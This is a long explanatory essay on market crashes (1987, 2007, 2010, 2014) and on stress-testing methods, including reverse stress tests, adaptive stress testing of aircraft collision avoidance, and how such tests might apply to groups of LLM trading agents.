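On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell by 22.6%, compared with 12.8% on the worst day of the 1929 crash. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) found that an initial decline had set off heavy selling by a few institutions, many of which used portfolio insurance. This meant selling shares as the market fell to keep a portfolio above a chosen floor. Most portfolio insurers sold futures on a share index, which were quicker and cheaper to trade than the shares. Other traders then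 bought the cheap futures and sold the shares, which spread the selling to the stock market.

Grossman (1987) described the mechanism before the crash in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility*, which he prepared for a conference on 8 June 1987 and published as a working paper in August. In one example, a share costs $10 and rises or falls by 10% in each of two periods, and an investor with $1,000 wants to end with at least $900. Under a common form of insurance, the investor buys about 69 shares, keeps the rest in cash, and sells half the shares if the price falls to $9. This works well for one investor, but if most investors do the same, they all sell at $9 and somebody else has to buy.

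Grossman's argument concerns investors who set money aside to buy when prices have temporarily fallen too far. They have to do this before they know how many others are insured. Suppose that half the time nobody uses insurance and half the time most investors do. If the buyers knew which case they were in, they would set money aside only in the second. Because they don't know, they set aside an average amount, which goes unused in the first case and runs out in the second, so prices swing more than they would if the buyers knew.

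If investors bought their protection as put options, which give the right to sell at a fixed price, demand would raise the price of the options, and everyone could use that price to estimate how much selling to expect. When each investor carries out the insurance privately, there is no such price to observe. Grossman therefore proposed that exchanges collect customers' orders to sell at lower prices and publish the totals, which in the example of the ten portfolio managers would mean publishing their thresholds.

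He did not predict a crash. He wrote that his proposals addressed a "problem" that might not exist and might never exist, and that exchanges should measure the effect of these strategies carefully before changing anything. He also denied that his theory showed portfolio insurance had already made prices more volatile.

The dangerous conditions were only partly visible, because an attentive reader knew that the portfolio insurance business was large but not how large. In September 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *New ‘Program’ Trading Alters Face of Market* reported that the business covered pension funds with $30 billion in assets. The Task Force later put the assets under portfolio insurance at $60–90 billion at the time of the crash, after more than fourfold growth during 1987. These figures are hard to reconcile, since fourfold growth to $90 billion implies a starting point below $23 billion.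 The newspaper may have counted the funds' whole assets rather than the insured part.

A simple calculation could have shown that portfolio insurers would try to sell more than the market could absorb, provided that the tester added up their sales. According to the Task Force, a typical insurance model called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall in the market, a smaller fall than on the worst day of 1929. With $60–90 billion insured, that meant at least $12–18 billion of sales. Based on the Task Force's figures, all the shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange on 14 October, a busy day, were worth about $8 billion. A separate test of each insurer would have shown only sales that the market could absorb.

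Nobody was well placed to add up the portfolio insurers' sales, because the insurers sold in both the stock and futures markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised shares and options, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervised futures. The Task Force recommended that one agency coordinate issues that cut across the markets, with information systems to monitor all of them.

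Prices also gave little warning. Grossman had expected buyers to learn how many investors had portfolio insurance from how much prices moved, at least if only insurance changed volatility. But the Task Force found that volatility before October 1987 was not especially high by historical standards and had risen by similar amounts abroad.

News on Wednesday 14 October set off the fall. The government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets expected, and members of Congress moved to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Nobody could have used Grossman's theory to predict a crash that week. But by Friday evening, the market had fallen 10%, and the insurers had sold less than $4 billion of the at least $12 billion their models called for. The Task Force says that some aggressive traders understood the insurers' strategies, could see them falling behind, and had an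 opportunity to sell ahead of them. A few people could therefore foresee heavy selling on Monday, and those who acted on it added to the fall.

The size of the October 1987 crash would have been very hard to foresee. The Brady Task Force attributes a little over $8 billion of sales to portfolio insurers from Wednesday to Monday, although for Monday it lists only the largest sales. American shares lost about $1 trillion over the same days. The Task Force blames an "illusion of liquidity", meaning that the market could absorb the sales of a few investors but not those of everyone at once. An estimate of how much sales move prices, based on ordinary days, would have been far too low.

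Even a perfect test of portfolio insurance would have captured only part of what happened. Portfolio insurers were not the only sellers. In the first half hour on Monday, one group of mutual funds accounted for roughly a quarter of the trading in New York. London's index was down 10% by midday, partly because a hurricane had closed the market there on Friday, so it had missed that day's fall in New York.

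### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, many quantitative hedge funds, which use computers to pick shares by statistical rules, suffered unprecedented losses. *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011) examines funds that bet on some shares and against others, so a general fall in the market should not have hurt them much. An early version of the paper quotes Goldman Sachs's finance chief describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures how much prices usually vary. If price changes followed a bell curve, a single move of that size would practically never happen, so the remark points to a flaw in the risk model more than to bad luck.

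The likely explanation is that many funds had built similar portfolios. When some of them closed their positions, the shares they held fell in price and the shares they had bet against rose, causing losses at other funds, which then cut their own positions. Because they did not have the funds' records, Khandani and Lo simulated the returns of portfolios built on five common ways of valuing shares, and found signs that funds had begun selling in July and continued until the end of the year. They also simulated a simple market-making strategy, which trades with whoever is in a hurry to buy or sell. It lost heavily that week but made money before and after it, which suggests that the traders who normally take the other side of such trades had pulled back.

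Khandani and Lo use transactions data to place one burst of selling between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. on 1 August, and a longer one from the opening on 6 August until 1 p.m. They call these findings conjectures. Even if they are right, the first burst was a warning only to someone who already knew what to look for. A fund manager on 1 August would have seen a bad 45 minutes in certain shares, without knowing how many other funds held them or how much those funds had borrowed.

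The general mechanism was familiar, since portfolio insurers had also sold together in 1987. The conditions were much harder to see, because firms advertised portfolio insurance, whereas hedge funds keep their holdings secret. The macro stress tests of the time would not have helped, since they examined how banks would fare in a recession. A fund could have tested itself by supposing that several rivals held its portfolio and had to sell half of it within a morning, but it would have had to guess the number of rivals.

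### 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, share prices had been falling all day amid worries about Greek government debt. In Senate testimony that month, SEC chairman Schapiro (2010) said the Dow was down about 3.9% at 2:42 p.m. and then dropped another 573 points, or 5.49%, within five minutes.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the official account, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2:32 p.m. that day, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The order led to the largest change in any trader's daily position in that market since the start of the year.

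Fast traders, other intermediaries and arbitrageurs bought the first futures contracts. The arbitrageurs also sold shares, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market. The fast traders did not keep what they bought. The official report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, says that between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. It calls this a "hot potato" effect.

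The program's rule could turn this activity into feedback. Roughly 55,000 contracts traded in those 14 seconds, and 9% of that is nearly 5,000. By passing the same contracts back and forth, fast traders were raising the seller's target for the next minute while adding almost no lasting demand. Each side's rule made sense on its own. The seller assumed that high volume meant many willing buyers, which is true on most days.

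By 2:45:28, offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. At that moment a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 p.m. the futures were almost back to their earlier price. Some individual shares and funds kept falling for longer. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

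Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every trade in these futures to work out how much the intermediaries could absorb. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they had traded on 3–5 May, and labelled the 16 busiest intermediaries "High Frequency Traders". Together, these 16 held at most about 4,000 contracts at any time over the four days, and the slower "Market Makers" held at most 1,500. The two groups' combined holdings stayed below 6,000 contracts, less than a twelfth of the 75,000 for sale.

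They also found that the link between price changes and the fast traders' purchases was the same during the crash as on the previous three days, whereas it changed for the slower market makers. A tester who had estimated response rules from those three ordinary days would therefore have predicted the fast traders' behaviour correctly but not the market makers'. The fast traders' usual behaviour could still do harm, since they sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, while prices were still falling.

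Researchers still disagree about what caused the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in a 2014 version of their study that the fast traders did not cause it but contributed by trading ahead of slower participants. The data firm Nanex argued that the large seller had not pushed the price down directly, because it had only placed orders that waited for buyers. But Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half its sell orders were the kind that trade immediately. They also argued that the link between the futures and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down, which would have cut the seller off from buyers in the other market.

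In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin examined the full record of orders and thought it highly unlikely that he caused it. They found the official account consistent with the data. Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", because buyers were already becoming scarce when the large order arrived.

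This disagreement matters less to a stress tester than to a court, because most of these accounts involve too few buyers facing a large sale, a mechanism economists had described before 2010. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a 2008 model by Huang and Wang in which a sudden excess of sell orders overwhelms the market makers and prices crash without any bad news. In the model, market makers keep too little capacity to absorb such orders because staying in the market costs them money.

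The Chicago exchange had prepared for something similar. It had designed its safeguard to stop falling prices from setting off one automatic sell order after another, and had limited the price move from such a chain to six index points. To do this, the exchange did not need to know who would sell on 6 May. The American bank test of 2009 examined whether banks had enough capital for a recession, and did not cover a price fall that reversed within half an hour.

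### 15 October 2014

In July 2015 five American authorities, including the Treasury, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint report about the turbulence in US government bonds on 15 October 2014. The yield on the ten-year bond moved within a 37-basis-point range that day but closed only 6 basis points below its opening level. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. it fell by 16 basis points and rebounded. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but no news during those twelve minutes explained the move.

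The authorities had detailed trading records and still found no single cause. They described how, at the same time, investors became more nervous and changed their positions, fewer orders were waiting on each side of the market, and automated firms and banks altered how they traded. The authorities sorted traders by type of firm, while Kirilenko and colleagues had sorted them by behaviour. Sorting by behaviour might have shown a clearer pattern, though it would not have found a trigger if there was none.

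If investigators could not name a trigger afterwards, nobody could have written it into a scenario beforehand. A tester could still have asked what would happen if many investors had to buy bonds while few orders were waiting. To learn anything from that test, the tester would have needed a model that simulates trading at intervals of seconds or minutes. A model that recorded only closing prices would have shown yields falling by 6 basis points, an ordinary daily move.

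### Judging warnings after the event

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This *hindsight bias* is hard to avoid in studies of crashes, because researchers start with the crash and look back for warnings. So many people write about markets that researchers can nearly always find one.

Grossman's paper holds up well because it describes the actual mechanism, while other warnings match the crash only loosely. In October 2009, about six months before the crash, James Brigagliano of the SEC told a Senate subcommittee that faster access to markets could help high-frequency traders carry out "momentum" strategies designed to prompt sharp price movements. WatersTechnology's *High-Frequency Trading Special Report* recalled his testimony after the crash. But he was worried about traders who move prices on purpose, whereas the official account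 of 6 May starts with a mutual fund company that wanted to reduce its risk. Someone acting on his warning would have looked for manipulators and might have left a crude selling program alone.

A fair judgement would also count the times the same warning sign appeared without a crash. According to the official report on the 2010 crash, traders made two other one-day sales of these futures at least as large in the previous twelve months, and neither caused a flash crash. By this rough count, an alarm for every sale of 75,000 contracts or more would have been false twice and right once. Even that overstates the alarm's value, because nobody would have chosen the figure of 75,000 before 6 May. The same problem affects an order-flow indicator that Easley and colleagues found in 2011 to have been abnormal in the hours before the crash.

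False alarms cost money for investors who act on them. Magazines were blaming computerised trading for wild swings in share prices as early as April 1986, eighteen months before the crash of October 1987. Between December 1986 and August 1987, the Dow rose by 44%. A pension fund that had acted on the magazines' warnings and sold its shares that winter would have had to explain for most of a year why it had missed the gains. The pressure to avoid missing gains also helps to explain why knowing about a mechanism does not by itself lead people to protect themselves against it.

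### What analysis could have delivered

The strongest case for analysis before the event rests on comparing the size of a sale with the market's capacity to absorb it. In 2010 the CFTC was already receiving the trading records that Kirilenko and colleagues later used. Its economists could have measured in April how many contracts the intermediaries were willing to hold, and asked what would happen if somebody sold ten times as many.

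Testers would also have needed to consider speed. In one of the two earlier sales, the same mutual fund company took more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts, or about 250 a minute, using manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. On 6 May it sold the same number in about 20 minutes, or about 3,750 a minute. If no other buyers had arrived, intermediaries who could hold 6,000 contracts would have reached that limit after 24 minutes at the slower rate and in less than two minutes at the faster one. A tester could have calculated these figures for any rate of sale without guessing which company would sell, and an exchange or broker could have used them to limit how fast a program may trade.

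In 1987, the equivalent calculation required the total amount under portfolio insurance, which Grossman's proposal might have helped to reveal. For August 2007, it required the combined holdings and borrowing of secretive funds, so an analyst could only have tested a range of guesses. None of these calculations shows how far prices would fall, because that depends on how many buyers stay away once prices start to drop.

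A remedy may not require knowing that number. According to the official report's conclusions, reproduced in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), a pause can give participants time to rethink their strategies and give algorithms time to reset. But a pause works only if buyers come back. If nobody buys, as with the ten portfolio managers with identical thresholds, a five-second pause would only delay the fall to 25%. Enough buyers returned within seconds in May 2010, but in October 1987 the selling went on for days, and the insurers still had billions left to sell after a weekend without trading.

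The programs in 1987 and 2010 were also easy to analyse. Their owners could state each program's rule in a sentence, such as "sell 9% of the last minute's volume", and anyone who knew the rule could work out what the program would do in new market conditions. An LLM agent that decides afresh each time how to sell 75,000 contracts follows no such rule, so a tester would have to run it many times, in many market conditions, to find out how fast it sells.

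## Reverse stress tests, which start from the failure

In a *reverse stress test*, the tester defines a failure and looks for the shocks that would cause it. Before May 2010, it could have helped to suppose that the market had run out of buyers and calculate how fast somebody would have to sell to cause that. The tester doesn't have to guess the trigger in advance, which answers part of the complaint about scenarios copied from the past.

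### What regulators ask of firms

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, consulted on reverse tests in 2008 and made them compulsory in December 2009, giving firms 12 months to comply (Langton, *FSA introduces reverse stress testing requirement*, 2009). The PRA Rulebook (2010), now maintained by one of the FSA's successors, requires a firm to test its business plan "to failure". In 2009 the Basel Committee, which sets common standards for bank supervisors from many countries, recommended such tests as a way to uncover hidden risks and "interactions among risks" (quoted in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, 2026). The European Banking Authority (EBA) included them in its 2018 guidelines on stress testing.

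According to the FSA's *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011), a collection of answers to firms' questions, a firm can fail before it runs out of money if the market loses so much confidence in it that others will no longer trade with it or give it capital. In a reverse stress test, the firm lists many events that could lead to this point, discards the implausible ones, and keeps those that would make it fail even after it used every available remedy. It may rank the remaining events by likelihood without estimating probabilities. It then strengthens its remedies or prepares new ones.

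The FSA did not set capital requirements directly from the results, so firms had less reason to tailor their answers than American banks have in the Federal Reserve's test. The FSA also said it might compare firms' answers to look for an event that would cause several of them to fail, such as the collapse of a company that provides a service to many. This comparison can reveal a shared outage but is less likely to reveal an interaction failure, because each firm works out how it could fail from its own assumptions about what the others will do.

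### The most plausible way to a given loss

Many different shocks can cause the same loss, so a reverse test needs a way to choose among them, such as picking the most plausible. In *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) measure plausibility by the *Mahalanobis distance* from normal conditions. This is roughly the number of standard deviations between a scenario and the average, adjusted for how the risk factors usually move together. If two factors tend to fall together, a joint fall is closer to normal than a fall in one and a rise in the other.

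For a scenario *r*, with average values μ and a matrix *C* that holds the factors' variances and covariances, the distance is

*D*(*r*) = √[(*r* − μ)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*r* − μ)].

The reverse test looks for the *r* with the smallest *D*(*r*) among all scenarios whose loss is at least the target.

Take two factors, *x* and *y*, with an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The portfolio loses 3*x* + *y*, and the tester wants the most plausible way to lose 6.5. In this case the squared distance is

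*D*² = (*x*² − *xy* + *y*²) / 0.75.

The loss is exactly 6.5 when *y* = 6.5 − 3*x*. Substituting this into the bracket gives 13*x*² − 45.5*x* + 42.25, which is smallest at *x* = 1.75. So *y* is 1.25 and the distance is about 1.80. The table compares this answer with two scenarios that a tester might choose by hand.

| Scenario that loses 6.5 | *x* | *y* | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only *x* moves | 2.17 | 0 | 2.50 |
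| *x* moves and *y* takes its expected value given *x* | 1.86 | 0.93 | 1.86 |
| Most plausible | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.80 |

*x* does three times as much damage per unit as *y*, but the most plausible scenario still includes a large move in *y* because the two factors usually move together. If the factors follow a bell curve, the chance of losing 6.5 or more is about 3.6%.

Breuer and colleagues instead set a limit on the distance and search for the worst loss within it. With a limit of 1.80, the worst loss in the example is 6.5, at the same point as before. With a limit of 2, it is about 7.2. For this portfolio, the two searches give the same information.

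Their paper also explains why they limit the distance rather than the probability of the region they search. Suppose two risk managers examine the same bond portfolio, one with 150 risk factors and the other with 310, and each searches a region that contains 95% of the probability. The second manager will report a worst loss 1.4 times as large, simply because a region with more dimensions has to extend further to contain the same probability. Limiting the distance avoids this.

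Breuer and colleagues then ask how much of the worst loss each factor would cause alone. If the shares add up to less than 100%, the factors cause a larger loss together than the sum of their separate losses. The ten portfolio managers with identical 5% thresholds are an extreme case. If bad news and a large investor's sale each lower the price by 3%, neither alone causes any manager to sell. Together they lead to a 26% fall, and each alone would cause about 12% of that fall.

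### The ten managers in reverse

For the ten managers, the plausibility of a shock depends only on its size, so the reverse test looks for the smallest shock that causes a given fall. To find it, the tester calculates the shock needed to reach each threshold, which is the fall required to get there minus 2 points for each manager who has already sold.

Suppose failure means a fall of at least 20%. If the managers' thresholds are staggered from 5% to 32%, a shock of 5% reaches the lowest one. That manager's selling deepens the fall, so reaching the next threshold, 8%, takes a shock of only 6%. Reaching 11% takes 7%, and so on up to the 20% threshold, which takes 10%. The smallest shock that causes failure is therefore 10%, the largest of these requirements. If every threshold is 5%, a shock of 5% is enough, because the managers' own selling causes the rest of the fall.

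| Managers | Smallest shock for a fall of at least 7% | For at least 20% | For at least 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, alone | 5% | 18% | 28% |
| Ten, staggered thresholds | 5% | 10% | 13% |
| Ten, identical thresholds | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The smallest shock that causes a 20% fall measures how fragile a particular mix of managers is. A manager who ran a reverse test on a single firm would report that this takes a shock of 18%, but when ten identical managers interact, a shock of 5% is enough. If daily price shocks followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%, a fall of 5% or more would happen about one day in 160, and a fall of 10% or more about one day in 3.5 million. Real prices have far more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so these figures overstate the gap, but the larger fall is still rarer.

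The tester can also hold the shock at 5% and search over the managers' thresholds. A fall of at least 20% then requires eight sales, so the lowest threshold must be at most 5%, the next at most 7%, and so on up to 19% for the eighth. Thresholds spaced two points apart, starting at 5%, meet this condition exactly. All ten managers then sell one after another, and the price ends 25% down, the same as with identical thresholds. A supervisor who had seen the system withstand the shock with three-point spacing might have assumed that any spread would prevent a cascade. Because this search changes the participants and not the shock, it can reveal a weakness that starts inside the system.

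### The smallest shock to a banking network

Grigat and Caccioli (2017), in *Reverse stress testing interbank networks*, ran the same kind of search on 44 large listed European banks. They knew each bank's capital and its total lending to and borrowing from other banks in 2015, but not who had lent to whom, so they filled in the network with a standard algorithm that makes every bank lend to every other.

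In their model, a loan loses value as the borrower weakens, even if the borrower never defaults. When a bank loses part of its capital, its lenders write down their loans to it in proportion. This reduces their own capital, and the process repeats in rounds. The search looks for the smallest shock, in the form of losses on assets outside the network, that makes every bank lose a given share of its capital after a set number of rounds. The size of the shock is the sum, over all banks, of the squared changes in those outside losses from one round to the next.

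The result depends mostly on λ (lambda), which measures how strongly the network passes losses on. If identical banks suffer a single lasting loss, their total loss after *T* rounds is the first loss multiplied by 1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵀ⁻¹. When λ is 0.5, each bank has to lose about 5% of its capital on outside assets to end up 10% down after 20 rounds. When λ is 1, a first loss of 0.5% is enough. When λ is 1.5, the figure is 0.0015%, so almost any loss would cause the failure. The model has no ceiling on losses, so this last figure indicates instability and is not a reliable estimate.

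Grigat and Caccioli found the same pattern among the 44 banks. As λ rose, the smallest dangerous shock shrank. It also became concentrated in fewer banks, because some banks had lent far more relative to their capital than others. This suggests the test could help decide where to add capital. Grigat and Caccioli raised the system's total capital by 5%, either evenly or in proportion to each bank's share of the dangerous shock. The two methods worked about equally well when λ was below 1, and the targeted one worked better above 1.

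Grigat and Caccioli calculated the benefit under the same scenario they had used to decide where the capital should go. A regulator would also want to know the smallest shock that could cause the failure once the capital is in place, since it may involve different banks. The ranking of banks was fairly stable. When Grigat and Caccioli changed each bank's capital at random by up to 10% in either direction, a bank's rank moved by less than one place on average and by six at most.

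Grigat and Caccioli's method makes the choice of shocks less arbitrary, but they go too far in saying that it removes the arbitrariness. The tester still chooses the target loss, the number of rounds and the measure of shock size, and that measure does not reflect which banks tend to lose money at the same time. The search is easy only because banks in the model pass on losses in strict proportion. If banks have thresholds, finding the worst shock can become the kind of problem that Hemenway and Khanna proved to be NP-hard. Grigat and Caccioli expect that numerical methods could still handle more complicated rules, though these may find a shock that is not the smallest.

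### Thousands of worst cases that hit the same banks

The 44 banks never react to their losses, whereas the banks in *Reverse stress testing* (Baes and Schaanning, 2023) can be forced to sell assets, as in fire-sale models. A shock hits assets that banks cannot easily sell, such as loans. Each bank then has to sell other assets to stay within a regulatory limit, and chooses the sales that cost it least. An algorithm looks for the shocks that spread the most losses between banks even though every bank responds as well as it can.

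Baes and Schaanning applied the method to European banks' holdings in the EBA's 2016 stress test and generated 10,000 worst-case scenarios, which fell into twelve geographical families. The scenarios varied widely within each family but tended to harm the same banks. They conclude that the exact scenario matters little as long as it puts enough stress on the most vulnerable banks.

This is the best evidence that a tester doesn't need the right trigger. The approach also avoids a weakness of searches that return only the most plausible scenario, which can miss one that is nearly as plausible but works quite differently. However, the evidence comes from one model and one set of positions. The same banks keep appearing because of what they owned at the time, and a different selling rule might pick out other banks.

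In *Reverse Stress Testing*, Düllmann (2019) raised a related doubt about an earlier draft, which covered 51 banks. The draft analysed only the 400 of its 22,500 scenarios with fire-sale losses above €40 billion, and he thought this cut-off could shape the results. He also pointed out that although the draft's shocks matched how asset prices had moved together in the past, this alone did not make a scenario plausible. The draft found that the banks that lost most from the initial shock were not the ones that lost most from the fire sales. This matters for interaction failures because supervisors relying on a test that stopped at the initial shock would have focused on the wrong banks.

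### Does a reverse test find failures nobody foresaw?

A reverse test can find a trigger nobody had thought of, but the tester has to define the failure first. In the table of managers, a tester who defines failure as a fall of at least 7% finds all three cases equally fragile, and only a larger threshold separates them. The form of the failure matters as much as its size. A tester who looked only for bad closing prices would not have searched for a swing like that of 15 October 2014.

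Still, naming a failure is easier than naming its cause. A short list of familiar outcomes, such as a bank that cannot pay, a market without buyers or a payment system that stops, covers many possible chains of events.

The search also covers only what the model contains. In Grigat and Caccioli's model, banks can weaken one another only through direct loans, so the search can never find a fire sale or a run like the one in the three-bank example, where C recalls its money from B.

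Breuer and colleagues estimate the averages, variances and correlations in their plausibility measure from historical data, so which new scenarios count as plausible depends on the past. They argue that a systematic search overcomes the bias towards history because it considers scenarios that have never happened, but this is true only of single events. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) also depends on the past, because it selects the shocks that best fit both the chosen loss and the historical relationships between risk factors.

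In the two-factor example, suppose that years of calm data give a correlation of −0.5, while in a crisis it is +0.5. The search would then return *x* = 2.32 and *y* = −0.46, a scenario in which the second factor reduces the loss. The tester would put the chance of losing 6.5 or more at 0.7%, about a fifth of its true value in a crisis. Interaction failures are likely to cause this error, because participants who all sell at once can make prices that normally move in opposite directions fall together. A tester can limit the effect of the error by repeating the search with several correlations, which takes little extra work.

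Firms that run reverse tests by judgement face the same limits. The European Central Bank (ECB)'s *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) describes one that 110 banks carried out for the ECB in 2026. Each bank had to find geopolitical events that would lower its main capital ratio by at least 300 basis points, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB publishes results of 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test* (2026). The banks came up with wars, trade and energy disruptions, sanctions and cyberattacks. But Pielichata's *Crisis?* (2026) reported that some had focused mainly on tariffs, so fixing the loss in advance does not stop people from choosing whatever cause is in the news.

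The ECB's criticisms mostly concern assumed responses to the shock. Sofokleous10's *Πέρασαν οι τράπεζες το γεωπολιτικό stress test της ΕΚΤ* (2026) reports that some banks assumed they could sell loans at good prices in the middle of their own crisis scenario. Several also expected only mild effects on their cash despite a heavy blow to their capital, which the ECB did not find entirely realistic. One bank might find a buyer in such a crisis, but if many of the 110 planned to sell at once, their plans would fail together, and no bank could discover this from its own test. A reverse test removes the need to guess the shock, but it still relies on guesses about how everyone will respond.

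### Reverse tests of AI agents

Published reverse tests of groups of AI agents are hard to find. The 2026 methods described above concern investment portfolios and company loans, and the ECB's exercise concerned banks. A group of programs with fixed rules would be straightforward to test in reverse, as the example of the ten managers shows.

LLM agents are harder to test this way because they may respond differently each time to the same shock. Suppose that each of ten LLM managers has a 60% chance of selling after a 5% fall, and otherwise never sells. If they decide independently, then in about one run in six at least eight of them sell and the price falls by 20% or more. If they all run on the same model and always make the same choice, the price falls that far in six runs out of ten. The tester therefore has to include a probability in the definition of failure. For instance, the tester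 could look for the smallest shock that causes a 20% fall in at least one run in ten, and would have to estimate it from repeated runs at each shock size.

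## Automated search for worst cases

In an automated search, a program runs the system under test repeatedly and uses each result to choose what to try next. Testers can use this method on AI agents whose rules nobody can write down, because it needs only a way to run the system, whether the real software or a simulator that contains it. Reverse tests like Grigat and Caccioli's need response rules simple enough to work backwards through. In both methods, the tester has to define the failure first.

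### Rewarding failures that are likely

Engineers developed much of this method for aircraft and cars. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a *learned adversary*, a program that controls the random events around a system and learns by trial and error to make the system fail. Three things define its task:

- The *state* is the simulated situation at a given moment, such as the positions and speeds of two aircraft.
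- The *disturbance* is what the adversary changes next, such as the wind or another pilot's manoeuvre.
- The *reward* is the score that the adversary learns to maximise.

At each step, the adversary receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, which is lower for rarer events. If the run ends without a failure, it also loses points for the *miss distance*, a measure of how far the system stayed from failing. Write *x*ₜ for the disturbance at step *t*, *s*ₜ for the state and *d* for the miss distance, which is zero after a failure. Then

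total reward = the sum over all *t* of log *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) − *d*.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. So if the penalty for ending without a failure is large enough, the highest reward goes to the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. Without the probabilities in the reward, the search would return failures of little interest because, as Lee and colleagues point out, an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment.

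In the example of the ten portfolio managers with thresholds staggered from 5% to 32%, a fall of 20% within five trading days counts as a failure. The adversary chooses each day's news, which lowers the price before any manager sells. If daily news follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%, a shock of *x*% adds −*x*²/8 to the reward, ignoring a constant that is the same for every week.

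| News during the week | Final fall | Miss distance | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 | −20.0 |
| 1% fall every day | 7% | 13 | −13.6 |
| One 10% fall | 22% | 0 | −12.5 |
| Two 5% falls | 22% | 0 | −6.3 |
| 2% fall every day | 22% | 0 | −2.5 |

A week of 1% falls scores better than a quiet week even though nothing has failed, which steers the search towards worse news. The scenario that scores best is five ordinary bad days in a row. The reverse test in the previous section considered only a single shock and returned a 10% fall. Under this bell curve, a fall that large happens on about one day in 3.5 million, but a total fall of 10% or more over five days happens in about one week in 80.

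Lee and colleagues used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of the sequences tried so far. At each branch, it picks the option with the highest total of average reward and a bonus for rarely tried options. The method does not need access to the system's internal workings. The adversary can choose the seed of the simulator's random number generator, and reusing the same seeds reproduces the same run.

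### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system the American aviation regulator was then developing to tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The adversary controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. Once they received one, they obeyed it after five seconds.

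With two aircraft, the search found a near-collision from 18 of 100 starting positions, using 2,000 simulations for each position. With three aircraft and 1,000 simulations per position, it found one from 25 of 100. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling found none in the same computing time. The 18% and 25% are not accident rates, because the researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and the search then steered the aircraft toward a collision.

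ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, using messages that settle which one climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In one of the three-aircraft failures, all three received conflicting messages and followed the same climb rate, so they converged without gaining any vertical separation. No test of two aircraft could have revealed this interaction failure. The developers already knew of the problem, but the search found it without anyone describing it to the program.

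Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side and rewarded failures that happened in only one. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with the older system.

The same design could isolate interaction failures. A tester could run the ten managers in two simulators, one where their sales move the price and one where they don't, and reward the search only for failures that occur in the first but not the second. The week of 2% falls would qualify, because the price falls by 22% in the first simulator and by 10% in the second.

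### From finding a failure to estimating its rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes finding any failure, finding the most probable one and estimating how often failures happen. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable one. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a neural network trained to choose disturbances found failures that were more probable than those tree search found, and it found them more efficiently. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applied the method to software that predicts an aircraft's path.

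Testers can estimate how often rare failures happen with *importance sampling*, which makes failures common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. A single day's news makes the ten staggered managers fail on about one day in 3.5 million, so a thousand random days would almost certainly include no failure. If the tester instead draws shocks from a bell curve centred on 10%, about half the runs fail. The tester then weights each failure by how likely its shock is in reality relative to the simulation, so a failure caused by a 10% shock counts as about 3.7 millionths of a failure. A thousand such runs estimate the true rate with a typical error of about 8%, which random sampling would need some 600 million runs to match.

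In 2023 Feng and colleagues combined a learned adversary with this kind of correction to test automated vehicles. They trained simulated cars to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments around a real vehicle on a test track, and reported that this made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

These methods are not specific to vehicles. In a simulated market, the adversary could control the timing of news or one large seller's orders. However, the methods need a good estimate of how probable each disturbance is. Lee and colleagues could use a model of two-aircraft encounters based on radar records of American airspace, but no comparable record exists of how large numbers of AI traders behave under stress.

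### Trading agents under preset shocks

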